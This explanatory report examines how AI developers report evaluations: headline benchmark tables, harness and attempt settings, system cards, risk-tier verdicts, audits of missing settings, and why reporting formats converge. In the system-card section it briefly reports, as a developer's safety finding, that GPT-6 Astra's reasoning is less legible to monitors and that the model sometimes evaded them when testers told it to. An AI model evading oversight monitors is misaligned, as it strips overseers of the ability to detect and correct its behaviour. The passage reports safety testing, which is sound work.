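# Shared formats for reporting AI evaluations, and what departures from them say about credibility

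## What do AI developers publish when they release a model?

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a large AI model, it also publishes measurements of the model. Customers use them to choose between models, and governments and journalists use them to judge how capable and how dangerous the models have become. Few of these readers could run the tests themselves. By 2026 a major release usually comes with three things. The launch announcement includes a headline table that compares the new model's test scores with those of its rivals. The system card, a much longer document, describes the model's capabilities, the safety tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. The developer also gives a verdict on whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the company's published policy (its safety framework) requires stronger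 safeguards. Developers began publishing most of this without any law requiring it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, came with all three. A successor followed on November 17, but the pattern has not changed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) both start with performance, move on to cybersecurity, and end with safety and availability.

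### The headline table

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, ends with forty rows of scores in nine groups, from coding to long documents. The columns show results for Astra, OpenAI's previous model GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models from Anthropic and one Gemini model from Google. Astra leads in most rows, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, it scores 57.2% against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Many cells contain only a dash, and the Gemini column has figures in eight of the forty rows.

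Nearly every row is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare models. Eight rows are labeled "internal", which means OpenAI built the test and outsiders cannot easily repeat it. Most of the others are tests that several developers report.

The software that gives a benchmark's tasks to the model and scores the answers is called the harness. It is one of the evaluation settings, the conditions under which a score was produced, which also include the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the computing budget. OpenAI gives some of these settings in seventeen footnotes and a general note. According to the general note, each score is the best the model reached at any level of reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers), so two scores in the same column may come from different configurations.

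### Why the settings matter

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. The simplest measure, pass@1, is the share of tasks a model gets right with one attempt at each. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code, Astra scores 88.0% with one attempt per task and 99.2% with four attempts, when one success is enough. The same two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol are 55.9% and 68.7%.

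With another measure, cons@k, the tester collects k answers to each task and grades only the most common one. If a model has a 60% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly, and repeated answers are independent, its pass@1 is 60%. The majority of three answers is right when all three are right, which has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216, or when exactly two are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the model's cons@3 is 64.8%. With five answers, the same model would score 68.3%. If one correct answer out of three were enough, it would score 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%, which is absurd for yes-or-no questions because anyone allowed to answer both ways can't fail.

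Voting improves a score only if the model's mistakes vary between attempts. A model that always gets the same 60% of questions right gains nothing from a vote, and one that has a 40% chance of being right on each question does worse with three votes (35.2%) than with one. On SRE-Bench, if Sol had an independent 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve about 96% of the tasks in four attempts. OpenAI measured 68.7%, because Sol fails many of the same tasks each time. Readers therefore cannot calculate one kind of score from another and need to be told which kind a developer is reporting.

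Other settings work in the same way. Testers may put solved examples, or "shots", in the prompt. A five-shot test includes five worked questions before the real one, and a zero-shot test includes none. Testers may also let the model use tools, such as web search or running code, which is why the row for Humanity's Last Exam is marked "w/ tools". Limits on time or steps matter too. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5% on a test of exploiting recent flaws in the Chrome browser, but OpenAI explains in a footnote that the benchmark's 300-turn limit held the model back, and that it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

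The harness itself can matter most of all. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

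| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's headline table lists 99.9% for Astra next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage had repeated both scores without mentioning this. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra in the Provider Adapter beats Astra at full effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. OpenAI did disclose Astra's harness in a footnote. But it had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), how much the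 Provider Adapter's two features helped Sol, so a matched comparison would very likely have given Sol a higher score. In the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which reduces Astra's lead from the headline table's factor of thirteen to a factor of eight.

ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. One shows how models compare under the same minimal interface, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels each one.

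### Who ran the test

A first-party result is a score that the model's developer produced and reported, while a third-party result comes from someone else. For example, OpenAI's scores for Astra on its internal tests are first-party, and ARC Prize's scores for Astra are third-party.

A single headline table can mix developers' own results with third-party results. OpenAI ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, and used one of its own models as the grader, so those Claude scores are third-party results from a competitor. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the benchmark's creators reproduced the Claude score. The Claude scores on BenchCAD reflect three changes to the test that Anthropic describes in its own system card. In two rows, the scores labeled Claude Fable are from Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. All of this is in the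 footnotes, but a reader who only scans a row will assume the scores were produced the same way.

### One score taken apart

The short form of a result gives a model, a benchmark and a number, as in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH." *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how much the short form leaves out. In the paper's database of public scores, the claim resolves to a path with five levels. Of the scores in the database, 96.5% lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun the evaluation.

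A sentence that reports a score of 0.994 on "MATH" names only a family of related benchmarks. The next level down is the collection in which the score appeared. This one belongs to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other firms' models, so the result is third-party. Below that are the benchmark itself, MATH-500, which is a selection of 500 problems from the much larger original set; a part of the benchmark labeled "advanced-math"; and the metric, accuracy, which is the share of correct answers. A reader who saw only "MATH" could compare this score with another model's score on the full MATH set without realizing that the two came from different sets of problems.

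Reported scores for the same model can differ widely even when the benchmark is named exactly. Reuel and colleagues list three organisations that report GPT-5's score on MATH-500, and the results range from 84.7%, at the website LLM Stats, to 98.9%, at Artificial Analysis, a gap of about 71 of the 500 problems. The 98.9% is also half a point below the 0.994 in the example, although both are attributed to Artificial Analysis. A different level of reasoning effort or a later run could explain that difference, but the five-level path has no field for either. The 98.9% is presumably an average over several runs, because a single pass over 500 problems gives a score in steps of 0.2 points, which allows 98.8% or 99.0% but not 98.9%. The short form doesn't include the number of runs either.

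### The system card

The system card descends from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card was meant to be a one- or two-page record accompanying any trained model. It would state the model's intended uses, the data behind it and how well it worked for different groups of people, so that a face-analysis model's good average score would not hide a poor one for, say, older women. Developers widely adopted the name. As language models became general products, they had more to report than accuracy, including filters, usage policies and attempts by hired testers to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI called the document it published with GPT-4 in March 2023 a system card because it covered the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. Some developers still call much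 the same document a "model card".

These reports have grown a great deal since 2019. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers training data, the company's internal use of the model, harmful requests, resistance to manipulation, health advice, false statements and alignment, meaning whether the model does what its users and developer intend. The section on dangerous capabilities does not begin until page 71. Outside testers also contributed, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and the company Apollo Research.

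A system card can include unfavourable findings that would look out of place in a headline table. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of misbehaviour, is less revealing than its predecessor's, and that the model sometimes managed to evade the monitors when testers told it to. The company also warns that its tests and graders change over time, so scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones. A card can also be revised after launch, so scores copied from the first version may be wrong. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI replaced the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

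### The verdict on risk

On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had defined this level before the release. A model reaches it if it can find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

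Unlike a score, the verdict determines which safeguards a model needs. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level can't be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, safeguards are also required during development. For Astra, OpenAI reports stricter isolation, encryption of the stored model and an alignment test that the model had to pass before staff could use it. The released version also refuses some advanced security work, such as writing code to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable.

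The verdict is also a judgement, unlike a score. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, supports the verdict but cannot establish it alone, because no benchmark measures "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI also relied on expert assessments, which it weighed itself. Developers give a separate verdict for each category of risk. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the November successor is at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biological and chemical risks and for the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its tests under the level they help to assess, so readers can at least see which evidence goes with each verdict.

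### Convention, norm, duty and signal

Developers may publish all this for quite different reasons, and one and the same practice can have several of them behind it.

A convention is a practice that people follow because they expect others to follow it and benefit from doing the same. Reporting scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, looks like a convention. All six models in OpenAI's table score between 92% and 96%, so the scores barely distinguish them, but they let readers compare a new model with older ones.

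People follow a social norm partly because they believe others think they should, and they often face disapproval if they don't. Publishing a system card at launch is a norm to the extent that people would criticize a developer for not doing it, rather than just find the omission inconvenient.

Legal requirements apply to a developer regardless of what its competitors do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results, and to give it to regulators on request.

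A credibility signal is a feature of a report that should make a reader more or less confident that the result is sound. For example, ARC Prize ran Astra itself on tasks that are not public, which gives readers more reason to trust the score than if they had only OpenAI's word.

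## How alike are developers' evaluation reports?

Developers largely agree on which benchmarks to report. They rarely publish enough about the settings for a reader to tell whether two scores are comparable. Their safety reports cover many of the same dangers, but each leaves out details that another includes.

### Which benchmarks they report

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) checks influential benchmarks for faulty tasks. To choose the benchmarks, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues took the headline tables from five releases of March and April 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and three Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax's M2.7. They merged different names for the same test, kept the benchmarks that at least two of the five reports cited, and then removed remaining duplicates and tests outside their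 scope. They reasoned that a benchmark several developers independently choose must count as serious evidence of capability.

Two out of five is a low threshold, though. If five developers each picked 20 benchmarks at random from a pool of 200, the chance that at least two of them would pick a given benchmark is 1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 8%, so around 16 benchmarks would pass the filter without any convergence. A benchmark that four of the five share is much better evidence of convergence, because random selection would produce even one less than 10% of the time.

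MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, meets this higher bar. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for 56 public benchmarks in recent commercial releases. Their list includes ten releases from five developers between August 2025 and March 2026. Seven of the ten used MMLU, and GPT-5.4 used MMLU-Pro, a harder version. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek each reported MMLU at least once, but xAI did not report it for either of its two Grok releases.

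Those ten releases used only a handful of the other benchmarks. Three used BBQ, a test of whether models fall back on social stereotypes, and Grok 4.1 used one test of sycophancy and one of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Developers may share more benchmarks than this suggests, because Desai and colleagues only included tests that consist of a single exchange and that software can score. That excludes the long coding and computer-use tasks that now make up much of a headline table. But 39 of their 56 benchmarks are about safety, and the releases used very few of those, so researchers have produced far more public safety tests than developers report.

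The choice of benchmark also matters more for safety than for capability. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on the 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. Two tests of the same thing should produce similar rankings. For most capability benchmarks, the label hardly mattered. A reasoning benchmark agreed with a knowledge benchmark about as well as with another reasoning benchmark, so swapping one for the other will probably not change the ranking much. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, so two developers that report "bias" scores from different tests may be reporting quite different things.

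When developers use the same test, readers can compare their scores, but the test may not measure what it is meant to. Every release in the list that reports on bias uses BBQ, either alone or with one other bias test. But models' rankings by BBQ accuracy correlate more strongly with their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than with those on the other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Desai and colleagues found this pattern in both older and newer models. A higher BBQ score may therefore mostly reflect better reasoning.

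Wang and colleagues found that widely used benchmarks also vary greatly in quality. They had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, some from the release reports and others from papers accepted at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agent flagged major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks, such as a wrong reference answer or a grading test that rejects correct solutions. It flagged 5 of the 198 questions on GPQA Diamond and 137 of the 500 it checked on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of these flags are false alarms. People who reviewed 56 of the major findings fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. But the agent generally found more major flaws when it could also read records of models attempting the tasks.

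The set of shared benchmarks also changes over time. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for years one of the most reported coding tests. OpenAI stopped using it in its internal evaluations because the grading was unreliable. Wang and colleagues' agent had, on its own, flagged two of the tasks OpenAI gave as examples.

Two reports may name the same benchmark but use different questions. To count overlaps, Wang and colleagues treated every year's edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, as one benchmark. That is sensible for finding out what developers care about, but a reader comparing two AIME scores still needs to know whether they come from the same year's edition.

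### Which settings they disclose

The harness changes scores on MMLU as well as on ARC-AGI-3. LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in 2023, has two published MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8. The whole gap came from using different harnesses, and *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of what goes wrong when a score is quoted without its settings. The harnesses used two reasonable ways to run a multiple-choice test. One checked which answer letter the model produced, and the other compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each answer.

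Every Eval Ever is an attempt to store such details in one place, using a common file format for test results and a public database that anyone can add to. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and its contributors had found 31 different reporting formats. Those formats come from leaderboards, research papers and test software as well as from developers, whose own launch tables look much more alike.

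The largest check of what the public record contains is the Evaluation Cards project, whose finding that 96.5% of scores lack a basic setting appeared above. Reuel and colleagues took their scores from the Every Eval Ever database, so the two projects are not independent evidence. They matched up different names for the same model or benchmark, added descriptions of the benchmarks, and ended up with 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. Their main findings have different denominators:

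| Finding | What they counted |
|---|---|
| 96.5% lack at least one basic setting | 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric |
| Developers filled in 0.0% of basic settings, third parties 16.6% | 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from both |
| 98.2% have only one reporter | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
| 7.2% have scores that diverge by more than 5% | The roughly 900 pairs with several reporters |
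| 51.9% have scores that diverge by more than 5% | 181 groups of scores on the same metric from several organisations |
| The median benchmark has 10.7% of its documentation | 635 benchmarks |

For an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark, Reuel and colleagues looked for only two settings: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. The temperature was missing for 93.9% of the combinations and the length limit for 95.6%. Since 96.5% lacked at least one setting, at least 93% must have lacked both. For benchmarks of agents, which work through a task in many steps, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, but no result included either.

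These settings don't matter equally for every model. Desai and colleagues note that OpenAI's reasoning models, including GPT-5, only run at a temperature of 1, so a reader can work out the temperature of a GPT-5 result even if it isn't reported. Reuel and colleagues' basic check doesn't cover reasoning effort, which changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 45 points within the Standard harness. A result could therefore pass the check and still be impossible to reproduce, or fail it for omitting a setting readers can work out. The 96.5% is better evidence that the public record rarely includes even simple settings than of how many scores nobody could rerun.

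Each of the 180 pairs matches a developer's result with a third party's for the same model and benchmark, so comparing them is more informative than comparing all developers' results with all third-party results. Third parties left five out of six fields blank, and developers left every field blank.

Part of that gap may come from how the data reached the database. Every Eval Ever has converters that automatically copy settings from the log files of three popular harnesses, which independent testers often use. Developers usually publish their results as a table in a web page or PDF, with any settings in footnotes, as OpenAI did for Astra. A contributor who copies the scores may not copy the footnotes. So the 0.0% means that comparison tools can't find developers' settings, which is a problem for readers, but it doesn't prove that developers never disclose them.

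When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups, or 51.9%. Among all of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, only 7.2%, or about 65, exceeded the threshold. The lower figure presumably counts pairs as agreeing even when the organisations reported different metrics that can't be compared, so 51.9% is the better estimate of how often two testers get different results.

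That answer is still shaky. Reuel and colleagues apply the same threshold to every benchmark and ignore chance variation, even though two more correct answers on a 30-question test raise the score by 6.7 percentage points. Some apparent disagreements may also come from mistakes in matching names. In a check of 200 names of each type, their software correctly identified 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. If it treats two benchmarks as one, their different scores look like a disagreement. One of the paper's examples uses an ambiguous model name. Hugging Face reports that "Llama 3.2" scores 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models ranging from about 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

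The MMLU-Pro results are also more reassuring than the overall figure. At least two organisations reported results for each of 166 models, and Reuel and colleagues flagged a divergence for only six. The 181 groups are a small and unusual selection from the database, so there is no reason to expect half of all scores to change if someone else ran the test.

The 98.2% single-reporter figure depends heavily on which models are in the database. Many are little-known modified versions of open models, and nobody would expect several organisations to test each one. Desai and colleagues report that Hugging Face's OpenLLM Leaderboard covered 4,576 models on six benchmarks. That makes about 27,500 model-benchmark pairs. If they are all in the database, this leaderboard accounts for more than half of the 49,865 pairs there. Well-known models get far more attention. GPT-5, for example, has 213 results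 from 19 organisations, and 87% of those results are third-party.

Results that only the developer has reported are most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The safety figure covers public benchmarks, but many of the tests behind the conclusions about dangerous capabilities in system cards are private, so the figure doesn't show that outsiders check developers' safety claims thoroughly.

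**Documentation.** Reuel and colleagues looked for 28 pieces of information about each benchmark, such as what it measures and its known limitations. The median benchmark had 3 of the 28 (10.7%), which mostly reflects how far another project had got in describing the benchmarks. That project generates descriptions automatically from papers and code repositories, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one, so the median benchmark had none. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%.

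The database also has too many English-language benchmarks and large, advanced models to represent the whole field, and Reuel and colleagues expect the missing results to differ from those included. Their strongest evidence on developers is the paired comparison, but even there the safest conclusion is about where the settings can be found, not whether they exist.

### What safety reports contain

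Safety reports can be compared with a detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies in drawing up this checklist for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They point to other fields that have benefited from reporting standards, including medicine, which has guidelines for reporting clinical trials, and machine learning, which has reproducibility checklists. STREAM covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a bad test.

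The checklist has 28 questions in six groups. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, tests that people grade and tests that a model grades have separate sets of questions.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers scored most tests separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment. The table gives the main requirements in each group and some of the findings. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which all three developers used in some form, is a benchmark on solving problems in virology experiments.

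| Group | What the report should include | What the three reports did |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test relates to, results that would confirm or rule it out, an example question | None had an example question |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions, scoring method, who or what graded the answers | o3's clearly explained a change to one benchmark, ProtocolQA, but not what its answer format meant for VCT |
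| Getting the model's best performance | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and other methods | None described the methods in full |
| Results | Averages, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | For VCT, only Gemini's had labelled confidence intervals |
| Comparison point | Human scores and how the testers obtained them, or a reason for using something else | For VCT, o3's and Opus 4's had human scores and Gemini's did not |
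| Interpretation | Conclusions, evidence that would have changed them, forecasts, time for review, disagreements | None set out concretely what would have changed its conclusions |

When each requirement is judged by the best example in any of the reports, developers fully met 8 of the 23 and partly met another 8. No report met the remaining 7. Individual tests were documented less completely. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable requirements for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, but met 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risks. Anthropic met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and Google met 5 of 19 for its own.

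So a developer could have improved its report a good deal by copying what its competitors already did. For example, Google could have added human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have added confidence intervals. Neither change would have revealed anything dangerous. Reed and colleagues also suggest that developers could take some of the missing details from the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

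Two of these omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported the same VCT score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1, which suggests that the newer model was no better at virology. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so this was not an attempt to hide progress. But the report didn't warn readers that an easier format might not show a difference between the two models.

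Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed little more than that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of VCT, but the result is still far more alarming than a small improvement over earlier models.

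The requirements that no developer met are harder to satisfy. A published example question might help an attacker or end up in the training data of future models. Reed and colleagues argue that a developer could publish a single question with the most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of a virus. This would have helped readers of the Opus 4 report, which covered a private set of 33 questions on "bioweapons knowledge" without making clear whether they test factual recall or the ability to plan. For methods that a developer wants to keep secret, Reed and colleagues suggest showing the details to an independent organisation that can publicly confirm the testing was sound, and STREAM gives credit for doing so.

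The other gap is in how developers explain their verdicts. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally, but neither explained what combination of results would have led it to a different conclusion. Without that, a reader can't tell whether the tests could have changed the verdict.

Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no safety report for their main model, or too little about these tests to score. The gap between the three reports and the rest of the industry was therefore larger than the gaps among the three. All three reports also came out before STREAM existed, so the scores don't show whether developers follow it. All three scorers had helped write the standard, although they published their reasons for each score. They had the impression that safety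 reports were getting more detailed.

Reports on smaller open models look quite different. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) summarises published results for three models on a standard form. The form for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 63 languages and eleven capability scores, but six of those scores have no metric, and the sections on safety tests and outside risk assessments are empty. The form for OLMo 2 7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has one safety score, 80.6, also without a metric. Settings can also vary within a single report. The OLMo form lists 3 worked examples in the prompt for one test, 8 for another and 15 for a third.

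Companies also differ widely in how much they disclose about their models in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual scorecard in which academic researchers award companies up to 100 points for disclosing information on topics from training data to how people use their models. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but that drop is less reliable than the spread within 2025, because the researchers had changed some of the criteria and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

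### Competing proposals for a standard

Several groups have proposed ways to make reports more alike. Two of the proposals have names that are easy to confuse. EvalCards is a form that describes one model, while Evaluation Cards is the project that produced the large audit of public scores.

| Proposal | What it covers | What it requires | Use so far, as its creators describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
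| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmark tests in safety reports | Up to 23 items per test, with a three-page template | Reed and colleagues' scores for three reports |
| EvalCards | All evaluations of one model | Languages, types of input and output, a metric and prompting method for each score, safety results, outside risk assessments | Sample cards for three models |
| Evaluation Cards | Public scores from any source | No compulsory fields; the site shows readers which are missing | A public site with 5,816 models |
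| Every Eval Ever | Individual test runs | A few compulsory fields; optional ones for settings, uncertainty and individual answers | Over 200,000 results from more than a hundred contributions |

Governments have also published guidance. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on good practice for automated benchmark tests. Government institutes from several countries have written up joint exercises in testing AI agents. This guidance is voluntary as well, although some laws now require developers to report on certain risks.

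The proposals differ most in who has to do the work. STREAM and EvalCards depend on developers filling in a form or following a checklist. Reuel and colleagues are sceptical of this because new forms duplicate work that already goes into model and system cards, and few developers have adopted earlier documentation of this kind. Dhar and colleagues try to reduce the work by having software draft the form from existing documents. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a checklist saves time because staff no longer have to decide from scratch what to include.

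Evaluation Cards and Every Eval Ever avoid the problem by collecting what is already public. Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records because a stricter format would exclude most existing results. When two testers report different scores, as with LLaMA 65B, it keeps both, along with whatever is known about how each tester got theirs. Reuel and colleagues are also working with Hugging Face, where many developers publish open models, so that the cards can appear where people download the models.

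This has let both projects grow quickly without developers' cooperation, but software can't collect unpublished information. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a preregistration, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. A preregistration is a public plan that a tester files before running a test, so that readers can see whether the tester later changed the method or left out results.

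## Why do developers adopt one another's benchmarks and formats?

Few developers have adopted the forms that researchers designed as standards, yet they report many of the same benchmarks without being told to. Four mechanisms could explain this. Readers want numbers they can compare. Copying a rival's published score takes less work than rerunning the test. Shared test software comes with default settings. And companies unsure what to report imitate companies they respect.

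These mechanisms can operate together, but the way to get rid of a bad benchmark depends on which one keeps it in use. If developers mainly want to match each other, a credible sign that the others are about to drop it may be enough. If a setting has spread through shared software, someone has to change the software.

### What a developer gains by matching

A reader who learns that a model solves 64% of a set of tasks can't tell whether that is good without another model's score on the same tasks. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) write that labs win praise, downloads, citations and trust when they beat the best existing score, and that this draws other labs to the same test. Branford and Kraft don't measure how much first place is worth, but a developer can claim it only on a benchmark that its rivals have also reported.

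A rival's benchmark is even more attractive when a developer can copy the rival's published score into its own comparison table. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that its figures for other developers' models generally come from their published results or from public leaderboards, although it ran some of the tests itself. Without a published score, a developer must leave a dash in the table or pay to run the rival's model.

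Journalists copy scores too. R&D World (2026) took its Claude scores from Anthropic's system cards and its GPT-5.5 scores from OpenAI's launch materials. GPT-5.5's score of 83.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of working in a computer's command line, is labelled "with Codex CLI", which is OpenAI's own coding tool. R&D World kept that label, but others who copy the score might not.

A copied score can also go out of date. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it raised the older Opus 4.6's score on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym from 66.6 to 73.8 because it had changed its harness parameters. Any competitor that had copied the original figure was now understating Opus 4.6's score by 7.2 points.

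Some organisations rerun all the tests themselves instead. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), tested every model with the same scaffold, the software through which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code. This makes the comparison fairer but takes more work, and CAIS had to fix several problems in the testing framework. A developer also has less reason to do this, since a uniform scaffold may not suit its own model.

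Developers adopt default settings with even less deliberation. A team that downloads a shared harness gets a prompt, worked examples and a grading rule that someone else chose. Changing them takes work and makes the result harder to compare.

Developers can also benefit from imitating one another even if nobody compares their reports. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Governments and other powerful organisations can force a practice on those that depend on them. Professionals who share training and move between employers bring the same ideas of good practice with them. Organisations facing uncertainty copy others that they see as more successful or legitimate. DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations can grow alike without getting any better at their work,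 because looking legitimate has its own rewards.

A company writing its first system card can't know which of hundreds of possible tests customers and regulators will care about. If it follows OpenAI's or Google's choices, few people will blame it for the selection. Imitation could also explain similarities that don't help readers compare models, such as the order of topics in a launch announcement.

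### A coordination game

The philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives the classic account of how people settle on a shared practice without an agreement. It starts from coordination problems, in which each person wants to act in a way that fits what the others do, and more than one combination of actions would work. If a telephone call cuts off, for example, one person should call back and the other should wait, but it hardly matters who does which. For Lewis, a practice that people keep up in order to coordinate is a convention only if a different one would also have worked, had everyone followed it. People often solve such problems by precedent, doing what they did last time because each expects the others to do so.

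Suppose two developers must each choose between an old reporting format, A, and a more informative one, B. Each cell lists Developer 1's payoff first, then Developer 2's. The numbers are invented.

| | Developer 2 reports A | Developer 2 reports B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 reports A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Developer 1 reports B | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both developers would be better off if they both used B. But if Developer 1 thinks there is a probability p that Developer 2 will report B, it can expect a payoff of 3p from reporting B and 2(1 − p) from reporting A. B is the better choice only if 3p > 2 − 2p, which means p > 0.4. Developer 2 faces the same calculation.

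If each developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will switch, B is worth 0.9 and A is worth 1.4, so both stay with A. Each then sees the other stay, which confirms the expectation. The worse format persists even though both developers know B is better and neither has anything to hide. A public commitment that made each expect the other to switch would help. Persuading them of B's merits would change nothing, because they already accept them.

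In a larger group, a developer that switches alone is unlikely to bring the others with it. In a hypothetical group of five, each developer's payoff is the average over comparisons with its four rivals. If one developer moves to B, the others each have 25% of their rivals there and stay put. If two move, the other three each have 50% of their rivals there and follow. Until they do, the two that moved first are worse off than if they had stayed.

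Developers can also report both formats, an option not included in the table. If the extra work lowers the payoff by 0.5, the expected payoff from reporting both is 2(1 − p) + 3p − 0.5, or 1.5 + p. This is better than reporting only A when p is above about 17%, and better than reporting only B when p is below 75%. Across this wide range, developers do best by publishing two sets of scores, so an old benchmark may stay in use beside its replacement for some time.

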